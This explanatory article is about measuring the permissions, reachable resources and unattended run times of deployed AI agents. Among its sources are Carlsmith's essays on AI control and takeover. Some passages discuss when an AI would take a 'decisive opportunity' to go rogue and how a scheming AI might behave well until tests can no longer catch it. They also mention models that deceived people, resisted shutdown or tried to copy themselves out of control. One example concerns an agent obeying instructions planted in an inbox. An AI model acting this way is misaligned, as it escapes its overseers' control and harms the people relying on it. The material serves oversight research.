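# Tracking the permissions and autonomy given to AI agents

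## What is being tracked and why it matters

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, calls software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, and it may change files, send messages, spend money or start other programs. Companies and private users have been giving agents more tools, more decisions to make and longer stretches of work without supervision. Tracking permissions and autonomy means measuring, over time, the growth in what agents can access and in how much they do there before a person checks.

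Security teams need such measurements because an agent that makes a mistake, or follows an outsider's planted instructions, can damage whatever it can reach. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm, need them to judge how well the behaviour of today's agents predicts that of agents with far more power. That depends on how much power today's agents have.

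### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a small library of date-handling code that thousands of other programs download and use. Users report that it crashes on 29 February, and the developer asks an agent to fix the fault and publish the result. The agent opens the source files, finds the faulty line and rewrites it. It runs the tests, and when one fails, it revises the fix and runs them again. Then it uploads the new version to the public registry that other programs download the library from.

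Each of these steps goes through a tool, because the model only produces text. A tool is software, such as a file editor, a command line or the registry's upload program, that turns text of a certain form into an action and sends the result back to the model.

A permission is an authorization to use a resource. The developer has granted two: the agent may change the files of this project, and it may publish under her name, using a credential, a secret string that the registry accepts as proof of identity. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "affordance" for any resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system could affect the world, and treats permissions as the authorizations that govern its use. Suppose the developer's laptop also holds a file with the password to a customer database, left over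 from another job. Nobody meant the agent to have the password, but its command line can read the file, so the database is an affordance without being a permission. The same is true of the programs that automatically install each new version of the library, through which the agent's upload runs on machines whose owners have never heard of the agent.

A list of what people have granted is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can reach. The difference also affects how to record prohibitions. If the developer writes "do not touch the database" into the agent's instructions, she has withheld permission, but the affordance remains. If she deletes the password file, the agent can no longer get in that way. A tracker that records both cases as "no database access" fails to distinguish a rule the agent is supposed to follow from a barrier it would have to break.

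Autonomy is separate from both permissions and capability, meaning what a model can do under test. The developer might set up the agent to stop before every command and wait for her approval, or she might let it work overnight and publish the new version without her. The agent has more autonomy in the second case, although its model, permissions and scores on coding tests are the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the site of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and grades it by the role the design leaves to the user. In one of its examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs all day in the background with nobody watching. That agent has very little reach and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has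 more reach and less autonomy.

That essay's definition allows the "user" to be another AI, so an agent supervised by a second agent could count as closely supervised. A tracker meant to show how much people still direct and check the work should count only people as users.

Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) traces an AI's options to its capabilities and its environment, which includes both the setting in which its developer runs it and the state of the outside world. An agent's options can therefore grow without a new model, when someone connects it to a payment system, or without new permissions, when a stronger model takes over the same job. For example, a forgotten password gives no new options to a model that would never look for it, but a stronger model might find and use it. A tracker that recorded only permissions would miss the growth in options that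 comes from a stronger model.

### What good conduct is evidence of

People now watch agents work with real credentials every day. An agent that fixes bugs in a software library could slip malicious code into it, so each time the agent publishes an honest fix, people see it pass up a small opportunity to do harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith counts such deployment as a form of testing, provided the agent could not do anything catastrophic.

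Some observers find the results quite reassuring. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have so far. Carlsmith made a more guarded case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in November 2025. He complained that people who worry about AI tend to cite episodes like Bing's "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that turned hostile towards some users in 2023, as a sign that the problem is hard, without counting the scarcity of such episodes as a sign that it is easier than they feared. He also pointed out that fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training.

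He did not claim a clean record. He listed models that deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, and he called casual comfort premature. What he had not yet seen was a model doing such things for some strange long-term goal of its own. Mostly the models were trying to finish the task, or pursuing a goal that people could recognize from the prompt or the training, and he warned that this could change fast. (He also disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.)

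Conduct in small matters can tell us something about conduct in large ones. Carlsmith, for example, is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, though Bob has never had the chance to do it and get away with it. But a new situation for an AI agent may differ from all the earlier ones in exactly the respect that made them safe.

### What counts as a decisive opportunity

Carlsmith calls the untried situations "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts in which an AI could succeed at going rogue, which he defines as gaining or keeping power in harmful ways that nobody intended. An input here is the AI's entire situation, including its history and the actions available to it, so a new credential changes the input even if the instructions stay the same.

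Only some of these situations threaten everyone. In an earlier essay of the same series, from February 2025, Carlsmith defined a "dangerous rogue option" as one with a non-trivial probability of leading to success at some form of rogue behaviour. He called vulnerability to such options local when success would carry no serious risk of a full-scale loss of control, and global when a failure of both safeguards and the AI's motivations would have a non-trivial probability of causing one. A poisoned version of the date library is a local case, because although it could do great damage on thousands of machines, the registry can withdraw it and the owners can clean up.

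A decisive opportunity is a situation on the global side in which an AI system, or many copies of one, could take control in a way people could not reverse, even if success is not certain. This is a weaker condition than the older "decisive strategic advantage", a term Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. For example, a one-in-ten chance of permanent control over human affairs would be a decisive opportunity but would fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

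The opportunity can also be spread across several systems. Carlsmith treats each running copy of a model as a separate AI, and he considers both copies that work together and copies that go rogue independently. Copies of one model probably share its faults. Ten thousand bug-fixing agents with one narrow credential each may together have access that no single agent has, and an average per agent would not show this.

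The definition concerns an AI's options, regardless of its motives, so an AI could have a decisive opportunity for years and never use it. It is also worth recording whether working safeguards currently block the opportunity or people are relying on the AI not to take it. Carlsmith makes this distinction between vulnerability in general and vulnerability to an AI's motivations. Apollo Research uses "state of vulnerability" for a closely related condition.

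In 2025, Carlsmith assumed that AI systems had no catastrophic options in the situations where developers were then struggling to get reliable behaviour. If so, the record of AI conduct up to that point came entirely from situations without such options.

### Why conduct below the line may not carry over

One reason concerns incentives. By an AI's motivations Carlsmith means the criteria by which it chooses between plans, and he asks when those criteria would favour its best rogue plan over its best legitimate one. He sets this out in words, but a rough inequality makes the consequence easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that the rogue plan succeeds, *V* the value of success by the AI's criteria (after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps needed to get there), *F* the cost of trying and failing, and *S* the value of carrying on as instructed. The rogue plan comes out ahead when

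When *V* + *F* > 0, the condition *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S* is the same as *p* > (*S* + *F*) / (*V* + *F*).

An AI with *V* = 100, *F* = 50 and *S* = 10 goes rogue once its chance of success passes 60/150, or 40%. Another AI has the same *F* and *S* but *V* = 5, because it sees almost nothing to gain from power. Its threshold is 60/55, which is more than 1, so it never goes rogue. If every deployment so far has offered a chance of success of a few per cent, the two AIs have identical records, and even a million more observations at that level would not distinguish them.

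The numbers are invented, and real systems are less tidy, so *S* could be higher or lower than in these examples. A misaligned AI may pass up an opportunity today because it expects a better one later, which raises *S* and keeps the record clean for longer. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose by acting now. If *S* is −30 in the first example, the threshold falls to about 13%, low enough that most attempts would fail visibly. Carlsmith also allows that a scheming AI might be too incompetent or incoherent to hide. A clean record is therefore evidence against some kinds of misaligned AI, mainly those that are bad at hiding or expect to be replaced soon, but it is much weaker evidence against those willing to wait.

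The other reason applies even to an AI that sincerely follows instructions. Like a person, it may face something new when it first has real power. Carlsmith uses American football to illustrate how far testing can help here. Suppose an AI never meets a Miami Dolphins fan during training, and its developers want to be sure it won't press a tempting button when it does. They can train it not to press the button around other people, hold back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then check that it behaves well when it meets them. If it does, there is little reason to worry about Dolphins fans, because one group of fans is much like another. But a first real chance at lasting control might not be much like anything that came before it, and Carlsmith is unsure whether there is any principled way around this.

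### Small steps and a last jump

What a tracker can contribute depends on how access grows. Suppose the bug-fixing agent gets access in small steps, starting with a test server, then a live one, then the servers of many customers, then a budget to rent more. People can see how it behaves at each stage before they add the next, and check whether its good conduct carried over from the stage before. The record of conduct then covers rising stakes, but people can only interpret it if someone has also recorded what the agent had access to and when. A year of spotless logs is better evidence of how the agent behaves at high stakes if it could reach a whole company than if it could reach only a single project, and nobody can tell which from the logs alone.

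It also helps to change only one thing at a time. Carlsmith recommends that developers avoid raising an AI's capabilities when they first expose it to dangerous options, and compares two ways of testing a person who seems kind. You could give him the chance to kill you and take your money, or you could give him that chance after an untested drug has greatly increased his intelligence. His behavior is much easier to predict in the first test. A tracker can apply this by logging the date of every model upgrade beside the date of every new permission, so that the cause of a change in conduct can be identified.

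Small steps do not remove the difficulty, however. An AI that knows which situations its developers can safely test, and is waiting for one they cannot, will pass every earlier stage. Carlsmith concedes that its good behavior at those stages is then weaker evidence. Even with small steps, there is still one after which failure is permanent. This is part of a wider dispute over whether the gap closes gradually. The post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents reality as continuous, while a commenter on the post replies that continuous change does not remove the need to generalize from "before" to "after".

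Suppose instead that the last step is a jump. A new model might be good enough at hacking to use thousands of leftover passwords that its predecessors ignored, or a government might hand a large system of agents control of something vital all at once. We would then have no observations of how AIs behave in between, and more observations from before the jump would tell us little about what they would do after it. Tracking can still warn people that the jump is getting closer while they have time to withhold a permission, remove a stray credential or delay an upgrade, and they can do these things without knowing what the AI would do with its chance. The warning has to come early, though, and an indicator based only on newly granted permissions could miss the hacking case entirely, because the passwords may have been there for years.

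## Deciding what to record about each agent

A log of new permissions and model upgrades is useful only if its entries mean the same thing from year to year. Anyone building a tracker therefore starts by reducing each deployment, with all its settings and leftover credentials, to a record with fixed fields. This requires deciding what counts as one agent and which of its properties to record. Mistakes in either decision tend to go unnoticed until someone tries to identify a trend.

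### What counts as one agent

An agent has several parts, and they change at different times. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, turns its output into actions and, in some designs, stops for a person's approval. The scaffold is additional software that connects the model to particular tools, memory and services.

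Models are the easiest unit to count because few are important and their developers tend to document them. But a model on its own has no permissions, and any approval checkpoint is in the harness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that agents built on the same model can have very different profiles, depending on their environment and tools. A tracker with one row per model would not record the change if a company gave the model its bank login.

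Products are closer to what people use, but one product can run with very different permissions and autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty agent products, gives Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a range covering four of the five levels on the index's autonomy scale. In planning mode, Claude Code works much like a chatbot. With auto-approve on, it can take many steps without a person consenting to each one. The index entry would stay the same even if half of Claude Code's users switched from one mode to the other.

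Sessions and tool calls have the opposite problem of being too small. A session, or one run of an agent, is the natural unit for measuring how long agents work alone. But if we record only session length, an agent that starts a hundred two-minute sessions a day looks closely supervised. Its credentials may also stay valid between sessions. A single tool call shows even less. Reading a file and connecting to a server each look routine when recorded separately, even if the file contained the server's password.

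The most useful unit to record is probably the deployed agent, meaning one combination of model, harness, scaffold and credentials that one owner runs in one environment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly proposes "agent cards" that would list facts about the underlying system separately from facts about the specific instance, such as its permissions, whether it has a set lifetime, and whether a user or another agent created it. The record also needs the number of copies, since access can add up across them.

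Someone must then decide when an entry stops being valid. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change in the agent's tools, model or environment can invalidate the certificate. A tracker can apply the same rule by adding a new dated version of the agent's row after any such change and keeping the old one.

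### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang name each of their five levels of autonomy for the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps write a research report, and they keep its model, tools and environment the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and does the research, asking for summaries or suggestions | Full control |
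| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan and divides the tasks with the agent | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the references | Can pause the agent and ask for changes |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies a login, confirms the report's format | Answers when the agent is blocked or needs consent |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and the finished report | Emergency off-switch only |

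The scale is easy to apply to a design, but the essay's proposed test for assigning a level suits a tracker less well. Evaluators would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add increasing help from a user until it passed a success threshold. An agent that succeeds alone counts as L5. A weak agent would therefore get a lower level than a strong one, even if their owners leave both running unsupervised overnight. A tracker should record how the agent is used, regardless of how well it performs.

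The levels also leave out the stakes, as the essay's calculator example showed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by grading four dimensions separately. For autonomy they adapt the scale for self-driving cars, from A.0, where the system acts only as the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, no goal at all, through GC.3, where the agent breaks a goal into subgoals, to GC.5, where it can also generate goals of its own. Generality concerns how wide a range of tasks the agent can handle. Efficacy, its power to affect its surroundings, combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in:

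| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly. An agent that sends money through a bank's software does neither, so two careful raters could put it in different rows of the matrix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, all of which matter for payments.

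The two autonomy scales number their levels differently. When Staufer and colleagues set a minimum for their catalogue, they matched Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy level, A.3, to L2 on the five-level scale. A record that says "level 3" is therefore of little use unless it names the scale. Averages are also misleading, since a fleet with a mean of L3 could be all L3 agents or half L1 and half L5.

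### The fields of the record

A level is a reasonable label for a row, but people need the facts behind it to make comparisons from year to year. The eight fields below are a proposal. The last column gives example entries for an invented agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Field | What to write down | Illustration: a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reachable | Every system the agent can get into, including through leftover credentials | Invoice inbox, company bank account |
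| Read or write | For each system separately | Inbox: read. Bank: write |
| Spending cap | Per action and per period, with any limit on the rate | 500 dollars per payment, 40 payments an hour, no daily cap |
| Longest unattended run | Longest time before the agent stops or a person steps in | 6 hours |
| Who approves | A person, another agent or nobody, and whether consent covers one action or all later ones | Nobody for single payments; a clerk checks every 6 hours |
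| Whether actions can be undone | By whom and until when, for the worst action available | Only if the recipient cooperates |
| Time to revoke | From the decision to stop the agent until its last action has stopped | 30 minutes |
| Number of copies | How many run at once, and whether they share a cap | 1 |

People who manage agents inside companies asked for something similar in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026). They wanted a card for each agent showing its autonomy level, the tools it uses and "evidence of least privilege", meaning proof that the agent can reach only what it needs and has not inherited all of its user's access.

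Time to revoke is the field people are most likely to guess. "Immediate" may be wrong even if the administrator has a button, because actions already in the queue can still go through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that gets authorization for an order and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, but software that treats queued orders as already approved sends it anyway. Time to revoke is best measured in a drill with actions already in the queue.

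A record also needs to show why a field has no value. Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that a feature is absent, "None found" when they could find no public information, and "Not applicable" when the question makes no sense for that agent. Without these labels, an agent with no spending cap and one whose cap nobody looked up would both have an empty cell.

### What is granted, used and reachable

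Most of these fields have three possible answers: what the owner has authorized, what the agent has used, and what it could reach, including access nobody meant to give it. Suppose the payments agent's owner has authorized payments of up to 500 dollars to known suppliers. In a typical week it makes 35 payments averaging 90 dollars, but its bank login would also let it add suppliers and raise its own cap. The three answers are then 500 dollars a payment, about 3,150 dollars a week, and the full account balance.

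The configuration shows what the owner granted, and the logs show what the agent used. To find out what the agent can reach, someone has to take its credentials and machine and test what they give access to. This is more work, which is presumably why trackers tend to rely on configuration and logs. Use is only a lower bound on reach, and a drop in use may only mean that the agent had less to do that month.

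Differences between what an agent was granted, what it can reach and what it has used are useful to its owner. If the agent has never used a permission, the owner can usually withdraw it with little disruption. If the agent can reach something the owner never granted, that is a mistake to fix.

Shajari also distinguishes the ceiling an owner sets on an agent's authority from the authority that current evidence justifies. His example is a trading agent that its owners have tested only in calm markets. When markets turn volatile, the agent and its credentials stay the same, but the reasons for trusting it with live trades no longer hold. A tracker could capture this by recording the conditions under which the agent was last tested. Shajari's evidence is limited to scripted scenarios in one domain with a simulated broker, so the system he builds on this distinction is less well established than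 the distinction itself.

### How much can go wrong before anyone looks

The record allows a simple calculation, which again uses the invented payments agent. In the worst case it makes the largest permitted payment as often as it can until the clerk next checks:

500 dollars × 40 payments an hour × 6 hours = 120,000 dollars

This is the most that could be lost unnoticed through the authorized route, and losses would normally be far lower. If the clerk notices a problem at the six-hour check and revoking access takes another 30 minutes, the agent can move another 10,000 dollars. Ten copies of the agent with separate caps could move 1.2 million dollars in the six hours.

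If the owner adds a cap of 2,000 dollars in any 24 hours, the ceiling drops to that amount, a sixtieth of what it was, and the half-hour delay no longer adds anything. If the cap instead resets at midnight, the ceiling is 4,000 dollars, because the agent could spend 2,000 just before midnight and 2,000 just after. The record should show which kind of cap applies. Without a cap, the clerk would have to check every six minutes to bring the ceiling down to 2,000 dollars.

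A better model would change this part of the record much less. Suppose the current model sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong account and its replacement sends one in ten thousand. Over 240 payments at the full 500 dollars, the expected loss falls from 120 dollars to 12, but the maximum loss is still 120,000 dollars. The maximum matters when errors happen together, for example if someone plants an instruction in the invoice inbox and the agent follows it for every payment until the clerk checks.

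The cap allows only four full-size payments a day. A company that owes its suppliers 30,000 dollars a day will raise it, and a tracker should log that change with its date. The cap also works only if the agent can't alter it. With the bank login described above, the agent could alter it and spend up to the full account balance, regardless of the limit recorded in the granted column.

### Where the entries come from

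An owner can fill in such a record for her own agents. Someone tracking thousands of agents across many companies has to rely on other people's data, which comes in four main kinds.

| Source | Who holds it | What it can fill in | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The developer of the product | Length of runs, approvals, tools actually used | Covers one company's customers, and the company chooses what to publish |
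| Public registries | The registry's operator or the agent's provider | Number of listed agents, declared functions | Providers describe themselves; private agents are missing |
| Surveys | Consultancies, security companies | Whether firms have agents, what rules they report | Respondents may not know; some sponsors sell the remedy |
| Developers' disclosures | Published by developers, compiled by researchers | Controls on offer, default settings, safety tests | Selective, and about the product rather than its use |

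Telemetry, the usage records that systems collect automatically, is the best evidence of what agents do, and Anthropic has published a study based on its own telemetry. But the developer owns these records, so outsiders usually can't check them, and they don't show what else an agent could have done.

Registries are attractive because they are open to anyone, and researchers have used public listings to count the tools available to agents. However, providers choose what to enter. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents find and assign work to one another, each provider publishes an agent card at a fixed web address. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) counts 14 fields in version 1.0.0 of the card. Providers can sign their cards cryptographically so that others can check who issued a card and whether anyone altered it, but a signature doesn't show that the description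 is accurate.

Counts also depend heavily on the definition of an agent. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a paper about the Agentverse platform, cites a March 2026 count of 36,338 agents there, 34.8% of all those catalogued. It also cites a claim by Fetch.ai, the company behind the platform, of more than two million agents in the "broader ecosystem", about 55 times as many. Neither figure shows how many agents were running or what they had permission to do.

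A government registry might do better if registration were compulsory and it recorded the right information. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certification. These fields would help establish who is responsible for an agent, but they don't include its spending cap or the number of copies.

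Surveys reach private companies that appear in no registry. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents, in a sample of 1,993 companies, said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That could mean anything from one employee's trial to an agent with a bank login. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such industry reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Surveys by security companies that sell protection for agents have the same problem. A chief information officer who reports a number of agents may also be guessing. One practitioner in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* described thousands of agents that people create without clear accountability or traceability.

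### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is the main attempt to collect developers' disclosures in one place. Its latest edition, with data up to 31 December 2025, covers 30 products: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Staufer and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates. A product had to operate at L2 or above, change things in its environment, handle general tasks, and have either a large following or an important developer. It also had to be publicly available, so the index excludes the agents that AI companies run internally.

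For each product, the annotators filled in 45 fields using public documents and, where possible, demos. They ran no experiments. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 are empty. The gaps are concentrated in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) have no public information. If both counts define a missing entry the same way, only about 8% of the other entries are empty.

Most of the missing information is evidence from tests. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there is no information on outside testing for 23. Only four have system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests, that cover the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Another passage in the same paper counts two.) Staufer said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) that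 a report on the model alone is not enough, because behaviour critical to safety also emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in one each.

A blank doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The annotators gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. The Index may also undercount safeguards in products whose documents are in neither English nor Mandarin.

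The entries on control are the most relevant to permissions and autonomy. Chat assistants mostly operate at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms are at L1 to L2 while someone designs an agent and often at L3 to L5 once it is running. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. For four others that can act autonomously, the annotators found none, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once. These entries are relevant to time to revoke, but the Index doesn't record how long stopping takes. It also has no fields for spending caps, length of runs, number of copies or whether actions can be undone.

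Some of those facts can't come from developers' public documents. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run without approval. Only a customer's settings show whether its agents need approval.

The Index is also a weak basis for a trend so far. The AI Agent Index website describes autonomy levels as rising in parallel with the number of releases, but the 2025 edition covers a single point in time and includes only products with at least intermediate autonomy. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems, and only 9 fields carried over unchanged. This is a break in the series, a change of definition or population that makes later figures incomparable with earlier ones. The revised fields may well be better, but a difference between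 the editions could come from the revision or from the agents. Staufer and colleagues have published their full annotations and archived their web sources, so anyone could annotate the same 30 products again with the same 45 fields and list new products separately.

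## Measuring how long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the best-known telemetry on how long agents work before they stop or a person steps in.

### How Anthropic timed its agent

One of Anthropic's two sources is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. The calls cover thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so it had Claude score each call separately for risk and for the agent's independence, both from 1 to 10. Agents that make hundreds of calls per job count for more in this sample than agents that make only three. Anthropic also can't use the sample to measure how long runs lasted.

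The run times come from the other source, Claude Code. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can follow a session from beginning to end. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix. Claude works for six minutes, then asks which of two solutions she prefers. She answers after lunch, and Claude works for another four minutes. That counts as two turns, of six and four minutes, without the lunch break. The figures don't show whether she was watching while Claude worked.

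The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes around the time of publication.

Anthropic offers two tentative reasons for the fall. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which could have changed the mix of sessions. People returning from the holidays may also have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work tasks. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause is a combination of these and other, unidentified factors. The newsletter Latent Space reported a rebound in the same chart after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's text doesn't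 mention a rebound.

### A percentile can fall when nobody changes

An example shows how new users could have this effect. Suppose experienced users produce 10,000 turns in a week, and 20 of them last longer than 45 minutes. The longest 0.1% is 10 turns, so the 99.9th percentile is above 45 minutes.

The following week the experienced users do the same, but newcomers add 30,000 turns, none longer than 45 minutes. The longest 0.1% of turns now consists of 40 turns, and only 20 of the 40,000 exceed 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes, although no one has changed their behaviour and the number of long runs is the same.

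The number of long runs may have grown even though Anthropic's published 99.9th percentile fell to 42 minutes. If the number of turns doubled along with the number of users, the longest 0.1% of turns contained twice as many turns in mid-February as in early January, so probably close to twice as many lasted longer than 42 minutes.

A tracker can avoid the problem by reporting the number of runs above a fixed length, such as 45 minutes, next to the percentile. It can also follow a fixed group of users, such as everyone who started using the product before a certain date. The number of runs is more useful for measuring how much agents do unsupervised, and the fixed group for judging whether people are becoming more willing to leave them alone.

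### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, autonomy could grow quickly without a new model, because users would only have to change their habits or settings.

The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If longer runs came only from better models, Anthropic would expect a jump at each launch. The steady rise suggests that users gradually learned to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved.

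But better models could also produce a smooth rise if people take time to discover what they can do. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use from Jellyfish Research, suggests such a delay. Jellyfish is a company that measures the output of engineering teams. In its data from spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile run time for Opus 4.6 was around 70 to 100 minutes. Opus 4.7 started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and was near 90 by late April, within the older model's range. Jellyfish Research presents this as new models extending run times, but the late April figure doesn't show much of an increase.

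Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence than run time alone because it suggests that people stepped in less without getting worse results.

This evidence has weaknesses too. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. Interventions per session could also fall because sessions got shorter, so interventions per hundred actions would be a better measure. Even if people did grant more autonomy with good results, that wouldn't show how much more the models could have handled.

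### Why run time is not a time horizon

Anthropic compares its run times with the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to suggest the size of the overhang. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It has a model attempt many tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

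Anthropic says METR's five-hour figure and its own 42-minute figure aren't directly comparable. If Claude takes 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, METR treats it as a five-hour task, while Anthropic's data shows a 20-minute turn. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it. A long turn counts towards Anthropic's percentile even if the result was useless.

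People often confuse how long an agent runs with how long its task would take a human. Jellyfish Research, for example, extrapolates METR's trend, which is based on human task time, to predict agents that can "run for as long as 4 hours" on one task by the end of 2026.

The time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. For the same model, the 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes. If a single logistic curve in the logarithm of human time fits both the 50% and 80% horizons, the 90% horizon is about seven minutes. Someone who lets an agent work on a live payment system overnight would want a success rate well above 50%. There may be little or no overhang for work of that kind, but there could be a large one for code that automatic tests can check.

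METR's tasks are also easier to judge than much real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that all are scored automatically, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalize mistakes. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies and finds that models reach 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Both figures describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they are no less biased than a benchmark, but they are a reason to doubt that a high time horizon shows how much autonomy people could safely grant.

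METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

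That reading comes from a second-hand account, and it is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because METR has changed its set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The models also did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

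The uncertainty was already wide before the change. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so few problems remained that could establish an upper limit.

### Later figures

In June 2026, Anthropic published another large study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 but doesn't extend the run-time series. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. That average covers all seven months, so it doesn't show a trend.

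Jellyfish Research's 99.9th percentile run time of 94 minutes is not evidence that Anthropic's figure had doubled, because its data come from the company's own customers and it measures time differently. It counts time spent waiting as part of the run, and in a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. Its median of one minute is even less informative, because the formula adds a minute to every turn and so can't produce a lower value.

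*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the time that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spends on each user's turns in a day. The median total among OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours, nearly 88% more than on 7 April. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among business users and 50% among individuals over the same period.

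Agents can run for a total of 71 hours in one day because they run in parallel. That total could come from about three agents running around the clock or from 200 runs of about 21 minutes each. It therefore indicates how much work people delegate, but not how long any agent runs without human input.

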